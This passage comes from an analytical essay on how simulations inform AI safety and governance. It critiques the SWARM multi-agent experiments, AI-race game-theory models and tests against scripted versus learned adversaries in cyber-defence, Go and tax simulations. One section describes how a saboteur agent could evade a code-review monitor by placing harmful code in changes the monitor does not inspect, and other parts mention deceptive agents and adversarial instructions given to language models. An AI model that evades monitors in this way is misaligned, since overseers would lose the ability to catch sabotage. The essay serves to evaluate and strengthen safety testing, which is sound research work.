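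Part of the welfare loss from the tax also arises because the program subtracts the tax from agents' payoffs without crediting it to anyone, whereas a real tax raises money that somebody can spend. In a companion experiment, a 15% tax reduced welfare from 165.1 to 140.0, which the authors attribute to fewer deals. But 85% of 165.1 is 140.3, so the tax payments alone account for nearly the whole loss.

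In the strict scenario, however, raising the tax from zero to 30% increased toxicity from 0.294 to 0.313. The payoff formula doesn't imply this, so the tax must have affected which deals took place. This result is more interesting than the flat line for ρ, and it would be useful to trace how it came about.

Toxicity stayed at about 0.30 whether the program audited none of the deals or half of them, because the agents' scripts don't respond to penalties. Aiersilan and Savitt call the effect "surprisingly weak" and suggest that deterrence may already be as strong as it can get at low audit rates, or that the penalties are too small to change behaviour. The first explanation is wrong because toxicity was no higher with no audits at all. The second is wrong because larger penalties wouldn't deter these agents either. At most, a large enough penalty might push an agent out of the market.

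The SWARM paper gives a similar explanation for the effect of reputation. When past reputation fades faster, welfare falls from 117.72 to 108.16, which the paper attributes to cooperative agents losing motivation. But the scripted agents have no motivation, and the payoff formula includes reputation as a bonus, so faster fading reduces welfare directly.

### The purity paradox

The SWARM project also found a result it called the purity paradox. Populations in which only 20% of agents were honest had 55% higher welfare than entirely honest populations. If this were true of AI agents, it would be alarming, because an economy could gain by replacing most of its honest agents.

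The *SWARM* home page now describes the paradox as a measurement artefact that disappears when ρ is at least 0.5. The payoff formula shows how the artefact could arise. At the baseline payoffs, a deal's surplus is 3p − 1, which is positive when p is above one third. Once we subtract the harm, the deal is worth 5p − 3, which is positive only when p is above 0.6. A deal with p between one third and 0.6 therefore adds to reported welfare at ρ = 0, even though its harm exceeds its surplus.

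A dishonest economy can look richer than an honest one just by making more low-quality deals, if welfare leaves out the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers of deals, that an honest population makes 100 deals with p = 0.74 and a mostly dishonest one makes 290 with p = 0.55. Without the harm, welfare is 122 in the honest economy and 189 in the dishonest one, 55% higher. With the harm counted once, welfare is 70 in the honest economy and −73 in the dishonest one.

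The project's correction deserves credit. According to the same page, honesty wins by 43% across 21 configurations once the harm counts against agents' payoffs. But this reversal also depends on the scripts and payoffs. The project set how good an honest agent's deals are and how much harm a bad deal does, so a large enough h will always favour the population with the higher p.

### Harm among harmless agents

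The project presents its main lesson as one about interaction. The *SWARM* package page says the package measures failures that appear "even when individual agents are safe". *SWARM Safety*, a page for installing the framework as an add-on for AI agents, refers to harm "even when no individual agent is misaligned". This is an important possibility, as Schelling's model shows.

A simulation could demonstrate this only if its agents were all harmless on their own and became harmful together. Two of the package's examples instead include agents that are unsafe from the start. The quickest example on the package page, advertised as the user's "first emergent failure", contains three agents, one of which is deceptive. The package's beginner notebook includes an economy with adversarial agents that collapses around epoch 12 (an epoch is a block of rounds). The package page describes these agents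 as targeting honest agents, coordinating with allies and disrupting the ecosystem.

Some details of the collapse could still be informative because they aren't obvious from the scripts. The same page reports that the collapse sets in when between 37.5% and 50% of agents are adversarial, and that tuning the rules delays it but doesn't prevent it. In the paper's own adversarial scenario, the safety rules eventually shut down the economy, and trading stopped completely in the later epochs. Toxicity was only 0.308 because it is averaged over accepted deals, regardless of how many there are, so a regulator who watched toxicity alone would have seen almost nothing wrong.

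### When the agents can adapt

Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge many of these problems. They write that their agents treat taxes, freezes and audits as "mere accounting penalties rather than strategic constraints". They also note that every agent belongs to a known type from a fixed list, whereas real deployments will include unknown types that behave in unexpected ways. They add that the conversion from signals to probabilities needs checking against a large set of human judgements.

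This list is unusually frank, and its first item explains both the flat toxicity in the harm-pricing table and the weak effect of audits. But the abstract doesn't mention that item, so someone who reads only the abstract would think the simulations had tested how agents respond to governance.

The paper also offers a more constructive reply, based on a companion experiment that combined harm charges with an acceptance threshold that adjusts as the simulation runs. At ρ = 1, toxicity fell by 34% and welfare recovered by 137%. The paper also reports that welfare recovers when agents can learn to improve their quality after a rejection. It concludes that the collapse in the main experiments reflects the lack of adaptation and isn't an inherent effect of charging for harm.

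That conclusion seems right, so the main table shouldn't be used as evidence against charging for harm. The new result also depends on assumptions built into the simulation. Toxicity is measured only over accepted deals, so a rule that rejects more deals with low p will tend to reduce it even if no agent behaves better. Rejecting them can also raise welfare, because at the baseline payoffs, with both parties charged for all the harm, a deal is worth 7p − 5, which is negative for any p below 0.71.

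Agents that improve after a rejection can respond by doing better work, but an agent with a free choice might find it easier to inflate its engagement, as the deceptive script does. The experiment would be a better test of adaptation if agents could do either and had to find out which worked better. The project already has some of the tools for this. Its code repository, swarm-ai-safety, lists one type of agent that learns from past interactions and another that uses reinforcement learning to develop a set of skills.

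### Trials with language models

Aiersilan and Savitt also ran three trials with language models to find out whether their results would transfer.

In one, they used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to run agents in Concordia, a library for simulations with language models. These agents made 305 proposals, eight times as many as the scripted agents. Their average payoff was 0.544, against 0.551 for the scripted agents, and their average p was 0.752. They take the similar scores as a sign that SWARM evaluates both kinds of agent consistently.

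Another explanation is that the scoring isn't very sensitive. If it gives almost any polite, cooperative text a p of about 0.75, it will produce similar averages for very different agents. Scoring deals already known to be bad would help settle this. The trial shows that the software can run with language models, but not that a tax or a circuit breaker would affect them as it affected the scripts, which a regulator would need to know.

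In the second trial, the authors gave adversarial instructions to two Anthropic models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, over 54 episodes. They made 19 statistical comparisons, and none remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. They conclude that the models' safety training held up. But a small trial can easily miss a real effect, and they say their limited budget reduced its statistical power.

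This trial also revealed a problem with the outcome measure. Models explicitly instructed to be safe scored slightly higher on toxicity than the others. According to the paper, these models used cautious language about monitoring, which the scoring program treated as less cooperative. The program was penalising their wording, so their deals may have been no worse.

In the last trial, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini rejected about 73 of 80 opportunities to trade in a market with deceptive agents. Aiersilan and Savitt say economists would expect this, since sensible buyers stay out of a market full of cheats. They may be right, but the model might simply be reluctant to trade. A trial with only honest agents would test this, because if the model still rejected nine deals out of ten, deception could not be the reason.

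Llama made far more proposals than the scripted agents did, while GPT-4o Mini turned down almost everything. Total welfare depends directly on the number of deals, so a rule that had the same effect on each deal could still reduce total welfare by very different amounts for these two models.

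## Assumed payoffs: models of the AI development race

The agents in SWARM's main experiments made the same deals however much a rule charged them. In models of an AI race, the developers do respond to payoffs, moving toward whichever strategy earns more. But the researcher also chooses what each strategy earns, and the conclusions depend on those numbers.

### When losing is as bad as disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of this kind. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 causes a disaster 30% of the time.

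Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster with n teams is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. If µ and e are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. With two teams, halving e to 0.5 reduces the risk to zero.

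The model also implies that the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, a result few people would have guessed from the assumptions.

The risk, however, depends heavily on assigning a disaster a value of 0. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success exactly as bad as a disaster, so it has little reason to be cautious. If a disaster is worth −1 instead, a team gains as much as before from beating its rival but loses twice as much from each cut in safety. The equilibrium safety level for two teams then doubles from 0.5 to 1, and the risk falls from 50% to zero.

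*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar change in a model of two states that can either race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and C is the cost of a catastrophe relative to the value of winning. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, the paper's formulas give three ranges of C. Below about 1.6, racing is the only stable outcome. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, each state does best to pause whatever the other does. People who disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma may only be disagreeing about how large C is.

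### Safe, unsafe and conditional developers

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask when regulators should intervene. They use a different kind of model, from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population when agents imitate the successful ones.

Two developers from a population of 100 race to finish a project that takes W rounds of safe work. Unsafe work is faster by a factor s, which is usually 1.5. Each round, the developers share a market worth b = 4 in proportion to their speed, and safe work costs c = 1. The first to finish wins a prize B of 10,000, and developers who finish together split it. Regulators may catch an unsafe developer in any round, and a caught developer earns nothing from the market that round.

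Unsafe work can also end in disaster. A developer that always works unsafely has probability p of losing everything it has earned, and one that works unsafely half the time has probability p/2.

Developers can follow three strategies:

- "Always safe" and "always unsafe" never change.
- "Conditionally safe" is tit-for-tat: it starts safe and then copies its rival.

Developers copy one another's strategies rather than calculate which is best. Occasionally, a developer with average payoff f₁ compares itself with another whose average payoff is f₂, and copies the other's strategy with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁))), where β sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. At β = 0.1, the probability of copying is 88% if the other developer's average payoff is 20 higher and 12% if it is 20 lower.

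Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random. Han and colleagues assume this is so rare that each new strategy either takes over the population or dies out before the next one appears. They calculate the chance of each possible takeover, then use those chances to calculate the share of time the population spends on each strategy. The developers are still scripted agents, because they can adapt only by this rule and only among these three strategies.

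### Where 0.33 and 0.78 come from

The best-known result concerns an "early" race, where the prize is close. With W = 100, the prize is worth 100 per round of safe work, so we can ignore the market and the cost of safety. Payoffs are each developer's average earnings per round. Two safe developers split the prize after 100 rounds and average 50 each. Two unsafe developers also split it but finish s times faster, so they average 50s each if there is no disaster. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize.

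The table gives a developer's average earnings per round, with the numbers worked out for s = 1.5 and p = 0.6.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 100s(1 − p) = 60 | 50s(1 − p) = 30 |

Two comparisons produce the result.

1. A population of safe developers earns more than a population of unsafe ones when 50 > 50s(1 − p). This simplifies to p > 1 − 1/s.
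2. To see which strategy spreads, suppose half the population is safe and half is unsafe. A safe developer meets each kind equally often and averages 25. An unsafe one averages 75s(1 − p). The safe strategy is ahead when p > 1 − 1/(3s).

In a large population, the strategy that does better in the second comparison is more likely to replace the other. The conditional strategy has the same boundary in an early race.

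For s = 1.5, the boundaries are p = 0.33 and p = 0.78. Between them, developers would all earn more by working safely, but unsafe work spreads anyway. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone and recommend regulation there. Below 0.33, in what they call the innovation zone, unsafe work spreads and earns developers more, so enforcing safety would reduce welfare. Above 0.78, safe work spreads without regulation.

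In the part of the dilemma zone that starts at p = 0.67, a developer that trusts its rival to work safely has no reason to cut corners, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. At p = 0.7, for example, an unsafe developer facing a safe rival earns 45, less than the 50 it would earn by working safely. Unsafe work still spreads because a safe developer earns nothing when its rival is unsafe. Credible promises to work safely might therefore achieve as much as enforcement in this part of the zone.

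### Moving the zone

Anyone can repeat the two comparisons with a different assumption. The first two rows below use figures from Han and colleagues, and each remaining row changes one assumption. All rows use s = 1.5.

| Assumption changed | Safety is collectively better above p = | Safety spreads above p = |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Five developers in each race | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Prize of 100, with no monitoring and no conditional strategy | 0.45 | 0.68 |
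| Earnings counted per race | 0 | 0.67 |
| A surviving developer collects the prize | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| A disaster also costs both developers one prize each | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| A disaster also costs outsiders one prize in total, and welfare includes them | 0.17 | 0.78 |

The fourth row changes only an accounting rule. Two unsafe developers split the same prize as two safe ones, and they get a higher payoff only because the model divides their winnings by 67 rounds instead of 100. Dividing by rounds makes sense if they can immediately start another race that is just as valuable. If there is only one race, two safe developers get 5,000 each and two unsafe ones get 5,000(1 − p), so safety is collectively better at any risk above zero. This eliminates the innovation zone, where the model implies that regulators should not intervene.

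A later version of the game, in Fernández Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), does count earnings per race. They find that mutual safety is better once the risk exceeds about 0.13. The threshold is above zero because the prize in this version is smaller and unsafe work also earns more from the market.

The fifth row concerns what happens to the prize after a disaster. In the original model, a safe developer facing an unsafe rival gets none of the prize, even if a disaster wipes out the rival. If the survivor can instead finish the project and collect the prize, and disasters strike two unsafe developers independently, the dilemma zone almost vanishes. Han and colleagues already treat market income this way, since a developer gets the whole market for a round when regulators catch only its rival.

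It also matters who bears the losses from a disaster. Han and colleagues tested a version in which a safe developer loses some or all of its earnings when its rival causes a disaster. The boundaries for an early race did not move, and the abstract lists this among the model's robust results. But a safe developer facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize, so it can lose only its market income, which is less than 2 per round at the paper's settings. The test could therefore hardly have moved the boundaries.

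If a disaster makes each developer lose the value of the prize as well as its earnings, the zone moves to between 0.11 and 0.47. At p = 0.6, the advice under the original model is to regulate, but under the new one safety spreads by itself. At p = 0.2, the advice changes from leaving developers alone to regulating them.

If outsiders bear the losses instead, only the lower boundary moves, because those losses don't affect what developers earn. In the original model, "collectively better" means better on average for developers alone. Including users' benefits from faster progress would push the lower boundary back up.

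The original assumption has some support. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on societies of people and AI, argues that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users. But it also criticises existing race models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races and neglecting the people who use AI.

### One more strategy

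The list of strategies is also an assumption. In an early race, the conditional strategy makes little difference because a developer using it loses the prize to an always-unsafe rival after playing just one safe round. When the rival completes 100 steps of work, the conditional developer has completed 99.5.

In a "late" race of a million rounds, the prize hardly matters and developers earn most of their payoff from the market. With no monitoring, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p) each, so safety is collectively better when p is above 0.5. If developers can only be always safe or always unsafe, unsafe work spreads when p is below 0.64. In this model, regulators should therefore promote safety when p is between 0.5 and 0.64.

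Adding the conditional strategy reverses this advice. Unsafe work is now rare when p is above 0.25. The mismatch occurs when p is between 0.25 and 0.5, where developers stay safe although they would earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators in a late race may need to promote risk-taking.

The conditional strategy does so well partly because the payoff formula assigns it no risk of disaster against an always-unsafe rival, even though it works unsafely in every round but the first. It averages 2 per round while its rival averages 2(1 − p). This exemption is hard to reconcile with the rule that risk rises with the share of unsafe rounds. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) describes the risk as depending on the winning team's conduct, which would exempt a conditional developer because it loses.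 But if it faced the same risk as its rival, it would have no advantage below p = 0.5, and the case for promoting risk-taking would disappear.

A model's conclusions can change with the strategies it includes. Fernández Domingos and Han add a strategy that starts unsafe and then copies its rival, and they say earlier race models often omitted it. At one of their settings, it becomes the most common strategy when the risk is intermediate. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, reports that if developers can choose to sign binding safety agreements, regulators can get good results by punishing only those who break them.

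Even with the same strategies and payoffs, the result depends on who competes with whom. Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated the race on networks in which a few developers have many rivals and most have only a few. Unsafe work became much less common, which reduced the need for regulation.

### A safety rule that backfires

A model can depend on assumed payoffs and still be informative if readers can see how each assumption affects the results. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) is a good example. In its model, one company, the generalist, builds a general-purpose AI model and makes it safe to some degree. A second company, the specialist, adapts the AI model for a particular use and can make it safer. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product.

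In their simplest example, revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.5 and each earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of at least 0.49. This rule lowers the final level from 0.5 to 0.49, because the generalist can now add nothing and leave the work to the specialist. Reaching 0.49 alone costs the specialist 0.240 and brings in 0.245, so it complies for a profit of 0.005. The generalist earns 0.245 at no cost, more than before. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety in this way, by up to a quarter.

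Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule backfires no matter how the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The proof applies when companies choose only safety and costs have this shape. They also find the effect in simulations where companies choose both safety and performance.

The premises are easy to find and question. Customers must pay more for safer products, and the generalist must move first and expect the regulator to enforce the rule. The specialist must also accept almost no profit, but this premise matters less than it seems. If the specialist insisted on a profit of 0.1, the generalist would have to add about 0.11, and the final level would still fall to 0.49.

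In the model, requiring the generalist to reach 0.25, as it would without regulation, prevents the backfire. Requiring 0.5 from the generalist and 1 from the specialist doubles the final safety level and raises each company's earnings to 0.25. Both companies would have liked such an arrangement without regulation, but neither could have relied on the other to keep to it.

Laufer and colleagues claim only that weak regulation *can* backfire. As with the audit whose false accusations raised the harm rate, one example doesn't show what usually happens. To find out whether an actual law backfires, researchers would have to check whether companies that build general-purpose models do less safety work once the law covers their customers.

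Han and colleagues derive their boundaries just as openly, so a reader can move them with a few lines of algebra. But they claim more for the result, calling the model "directly useful for policy makers". To use it that way, a regulator would need to know where a real race lies on the map and that the map's boundaries are in the right places.

### Stated incentives and real ones

Race models are most useful for testing an argument whose premises someone else has supplied. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally and put survival first. They argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because racing would raise the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the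 AI. Anyone who favours racing on these grounds has to answer this argument, even if nobody has measured the payoffs.

Some arguments need only the order of the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the prisoner's dilemma behind the case for racing to dispute it, and cautions against putting much weight on the numbers beyond their ordering. In the table for p = 0.6, the order is enough to tell which behavior spreads, because unsafe work has the higher payoff against either kind of rival. At p = 0.7, safe work has the higher payoff against a safe rival, and unsafe work has the higher payoff against an unsafe one. Which one spreads then depends on the size of these differences, so Han and colleagues' upper boundary depends on the exact payoffs, not just their order.

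Han writes that data on the risks and gains of cutting corners are usually unavailable early in a technology's development, when regulators would most want them. A regulator who knew only that p was between 0.2 and 0.9 could not rule out any of the three zones, even if every other assumption were correct.

The models can still help a regulator decide what to investigate. Based on the table of changed assumptions, a regulator could find out how much time safety work actually takes, and whether a careful company could take over the market after a reckless one failed. Researchers can also make it easier for readers to substitute their own estimates. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, provides sliders for values such as the probability of doom. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the loss from a global catastrophe its own term in the winner's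 payoff, so a reader who thinks the loss is too low knows which number to change.

None of this shows that real developers have the incentives in the models. Roussel and colleagues point out that states are not single players, since a governing party may care more about the next election than the country's long-term interests. Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a race with fixed payoffs, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives a version of the same game to language models. These experiments can show how players respond to given payoffs, but the researchers still choose the payoffs.

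## Scripted adversaries: what surviving a fixed opponent shows

A scripted adversary carries out the same plan whatever defence it meets, unlike the developers in a race model, who respond to one another's success. A safeguard can therefore pass a test against this adversary for reasons that wouldn't hold against another attacker.

Suppose a monitor has time to inspect only a fifth of an AI agent's code changes. A researcher writes a saboteur that always hides harmful code in its longest changes. The monitor inspects the longest fifth and catches the saboteur every time. This result supports only the claim that the monitor stops this saboteur, though readers may conclude that it stops sabotage in general. An agent that learned which changes the monitor inspects would hide harmful code in short ones, and the monitor would never find it.

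An adversary's label can make the broad claim sound more plausible. In a popular set of battles based on the game StarCraft II, the enemy was supposedly the game's built-in AI on its "very difficult" level. *SMAClite* (2023) reports that when researchers changed the level and kept the same seed, the scores were identical to at least ten decimal places. The enemy units were following one hand-written order to advance toward a certain point and attack. As with SWARM's adversarial types, readers had to look at the script to find out what the opponent did.

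### The gap between the script and the worst case

Let L(d, a) be the average loss that defence d suffers under attack a, and let s be the scripted attack. The narrow claim is that L(d, s) is small. The broad claim is that L(d, a) is small for every attack a that an adversary could carry out. An adversary that wants to do as much harm as possible will choose the attack with the largest loss, which is its best response to d. The distance between the two claims is

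gap(d) = maxₐ L(d, a) − L(d, s).

If the script is one of the attacks available to the adversary, the worst available attack does at least as much harm as the script. The two do equal harm only if no other available attack does more. Testing against the script measures the script's harm, which is only a lower bound on the harm the worst attack could do.

Suppose a scripted opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. A win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Always playing paper wins 60% of games and loses 20%, so it earns an average of +0.4 a game, and no strategy does better against this script. But an opponent that can respond will play scissors every time, and the paper player will then earn −1 a game, a drop of 1.4.

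| Strategy | Earnings against the script | Earnings against a best response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +0.4 | −1 | 1.4 |
| Paper half the time, rock and scissors a quarter each | +0.1 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| Each a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Testing against the script ranks these strategies in the reverse order of their worst-case performance. A learner that trained against the script until it could improve no further would always play paper, which has the largest gap of any strategy in this game. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns of the same problem in more complicated games, where tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that exploit those opponents' flaws.

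Game theorists have a related measure called exploitability. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a policy's performance against its worst-case opponent. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) defines it for a pair of strategies, as the most that either player could gain by changing its own. For the paper player and the script, that is 1.4, the same as the gap. Only the script's side can gain, because paper is already the best reply to the script.

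### Trained defenders and unfamiliar attackers

Researchers have studied this problem most directly in simulated cyber-defence, where they use reinforcement learning to train programs that protect a computer network. Many use the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests in which a defender tries to remove an attacker from a simulated network. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) explains that the organisers designed the attackers for each scenario.

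The second contest had three scripted attackers. One knew the network in advance and went straight for the most important server, one explored each part of the network before moving on, and one did nothing. A perfect defence scored zero, and any other defence scored below zero.

In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) entered six trained defenders, one of which came second. They then changed the exploring attacker so that it sometimes wasted turns on machines it already controlled. Three simple baseline defenders, including one that acted at random, did better against the new attacker than against the old one. Five of the six trained defenders did worse, by 10.9% to 64.5%, but stayed far ahead of the baselines. The sixth improved by 27.3%.

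So a less efficient attacker can cause more trouble for a trained defender. Wolk and colleagues think this one succeeded partly because it returned to machines it had lost, which the defenders had never seen an attacker do.

McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found a larger effect when they swapped the direct and exploring attackers in a simulator based on the same contest.

| Defender trained against | Score against direct attacker | Score against exploring attacker |
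|---|---|---|
| Direct attacker | −19.0 | −104.1 |
| Exploring attacker | −79.0 | −61.0 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 |

The first defender scored 85 points lower against the exploring attacker. Even the defender that trained against this attacker scored only −61.0, so about half of the drop arises because the attacker is harder to stop. The other half, 43 points, arises because the first defender trained against a different attacker.

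Training against both attackers reduced the damage from a swap, but the resulting defender did worse against each attacker than the specialist did. The mixed strategies in rock-paper-scissors similarly score lower against the script but have a better worst case.

McFadden and colleagues also reviewed 66 papers that applied deep reinforcement learning to security. They judged that 23 of them failed to deal with changing conditions, most often because the papers assumed fixed behaviour by others in the environment, such as the attacker.

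### Attackers that learn

Swapping one script for another shows that how well a defence works depends on the script, but the second script may be far from the worst case. Researchers can get closer to the worst case by training an attacker against the defence they want to test.

Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, did this with four defenders from the fourth CAGE contest. The contest's default attacker chooses its next step according to fixed probabilities. Masukawa and colleagues trained a small language model to plan a whole attack, and a second model turned the plan into a program. They trained a separate planner for each defender and rewarded it according to how far its attacks got. For comparison, they used ordinary reinforcement learning to train attackers that choose one action at a time.

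| Defender | Default script | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| Hierarchical (HMARL3) | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| Hierarchical (HMARL4) | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
| Separate learners (MARL) | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |

The language-model attackers increased the defenders' losses by an average of 628% over their losses under the script. The gap is therefore at least 717 points for HMARL3 and at least 1,881 for the graph-based defender.

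However, the four defenders rank in the same order in the first and last columns. Someone who used the default script only to choose the best of the four would have chosen correctly, but would have badly underestimated how much that defender could lose.

We can't count on the ranking of driving programs staying the same when the simulated traffic changes, even if the other cars aren't designed to cause trouble. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the rule-following cars in a driving simulator with cars whose behaviour was learned. Driving programs that relied wholly or partly on hand-written rules scored lower in the new traffic. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) reports that Hagedorn and colleagues made a similar change in 2025 and found that the ranking shifted.

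The scoring may explain part of these changes. According to the same paper, some of the simulator's measures compare a program's driving with a recording of a human driver. This favours programs that imitate people. This bias matters more when the surrounding traffic reacts, because the recorded route is then harder to follow even for a program that drives well.

Editing an attacker's script by hand can expose a large gap without any training. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) changed the default script's step probabilities and target priorities. The score of KEEP, a graph-based defender, fell from −187 to −1,116. The score of H-MARL, a hierarchical defender, fell from −136 to −843, close to HMARL3's −850 against the attacker trained by Masukawa and colleagues.

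Rice and colleagues also tested KEEP against eight other hand-written attackers from the Trident project. KEEP scored between −99 and −206, and did better against seven of them than against the default script. The tenth script did more than five times as much harm as any of these eight or the default. A researcher who had tried only those nine could have presented the results as evidence that KEEP was robust, so surviving many scripts is weak evidence of robustness unless someone chose them by looking for the defence's weaknesses.

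### Beating a superhuman Go program

The best-known case of a learned opponent exposing a hidden weakness comes from the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The trained opponents won more than 97% of games against it.

These opponents won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well, and human experts could learn the trick and use it without a computer's help. A best response only has to beat one opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing scissors is a poor strategy in general, but it wins every round against a player who always chooses paper.

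*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three ways to repair the weakness: training on hand-built positions that resembled the attack, training through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and changing the design of the neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents.

If Tseng and colleagues had kept the original attacks as a fixed test, some of their defences would have passed it. The new opponents mostly found variations on the same kind of attack, so the defences had handled particular versions of it without removing the underlying weakness.

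### Taxpayers that learn to avoid tax

A safeguard may also be a rule, and people may look for ways around it without wishing anyone harm. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) studies this with a simulated economy in which agents gather resources, trade and build houses over ten tax years. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue is shared equally. Both the agents and the planner are trained with reinforcement learning, so the agents can change how they work when the rates change.

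*The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier paper on the project, reports that the agents learned to avoid tax by varying their income from one tax period to the next.

Taxpayers can sometimes lower their tax by shifting income between years. Suppose the tax rate is 40% on the first 100 of a year's income and 10% on the rest. A scripted taxpayer that earns 100 every year pays 80 over two years, while one that learns to earn 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays 50. A planner that tested these rates only on the scripted taxpayer would overestimate its revenue from the learning one by 30. The learning taxpayer aims to keep more money, so its best response is not necessarily the worst case for the planner.

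Zheng and colleagues tried to prevent the planner from exploiting taxpayers that had not yet learned to respond. They exposed the agents to highly random taxes early in training, so that the agents adapted to many different rates before the planner began to optimise taxes. In one version of the economy with four agents, the planner's taxes raised average welfare, weighted toward poorer agents, by 8% and a combined measure of equality and productivity by 12%, compared with taxes based on a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. These gains remained after the agents had learned to avoid tax.

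The agents learn their behaviour, but their utility function is still assumed. Each agent's utility is (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L, where C is its money, L is its labour and η determines how quickly extra money loses value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of tax systems also depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on agents responding only through the modelled actions. Real taxpayers can emigrate, for example. Zheng and colleagues say that their conclusions are not meant for any real economy.

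### What a fixed opponent is good for

One advantage scripted opponents still have over learning ones is that they stay the same, so researchers can use them to measure progress. *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulated a city in which 150 language-model agents tried to reach their destinations while 100 others tried to talk them into passing billboards. Both groups trained over ten rounds. The travellers' success rate rose from 46.0% at the start to 57.3%, but even in their safest round 70.7% of them passed a billboard. Because the persuaders were changing too, we can't tell from these numbers alone how much the travellers improved. Testing every round's travellers against the same persuaders would have separated the two effects.

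A fixed opponent also makes it easier to isolate one mechanism. In the fourth CAGE contest, restoring a machine takes several steps. If a defender sends another order to an agent still busy, the simulator discards it, but deducts one point from the defender's score if the order was to restore a machine. H-MARL has a built-in check that prevents it from sending such orders.

Rice and colleagues switched off this check and reran the same 100 episodes with the same scripted attacker and seeds. H-MARL's score fell from −136.43 to −282.41, yet the simulator carried out identical actions at every step of every episode. The whole difference of 145.98 points came from the penalty for discarded orders. If they had trained a new attacker for each version, differences between the attackers could easily have obscured this.

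A defence's failure against a script can be very informative, because one successful attack disproves the claim that the defence always holds. The failure matters less if the script relies on knowledge that no real attacker would have.

Passing is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on the script. Suppose half of all proposed defences are sound, and sound ones always pass. If 80% of unsound defences also pass, perhaps because their designers trained them against the same script, a pass raises the chance that a defence is sound from 50% to only 56%. If only 20% of unsound defences pass a less familiar script, the chance rises to 83%. McFadden and colleagues therefore recommend testing defenders against strategies they have not seen.

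### A trained opponent may miss the worst case

A trained attacker may not find the best response, so the loss it causes is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

In Masukawa and colleagues' results, HMARL4 lost 941 against the default script but only 315 against their ordinary reinforcement learner. Using these figures to measure the gap would give −626, which is impossible for a true best response because the attacker could have copied the script. The training had failed to find an attack that was already available. A researcher who tested HMARL4 only against this learner would have thought it far safer than tests against the script had shown.

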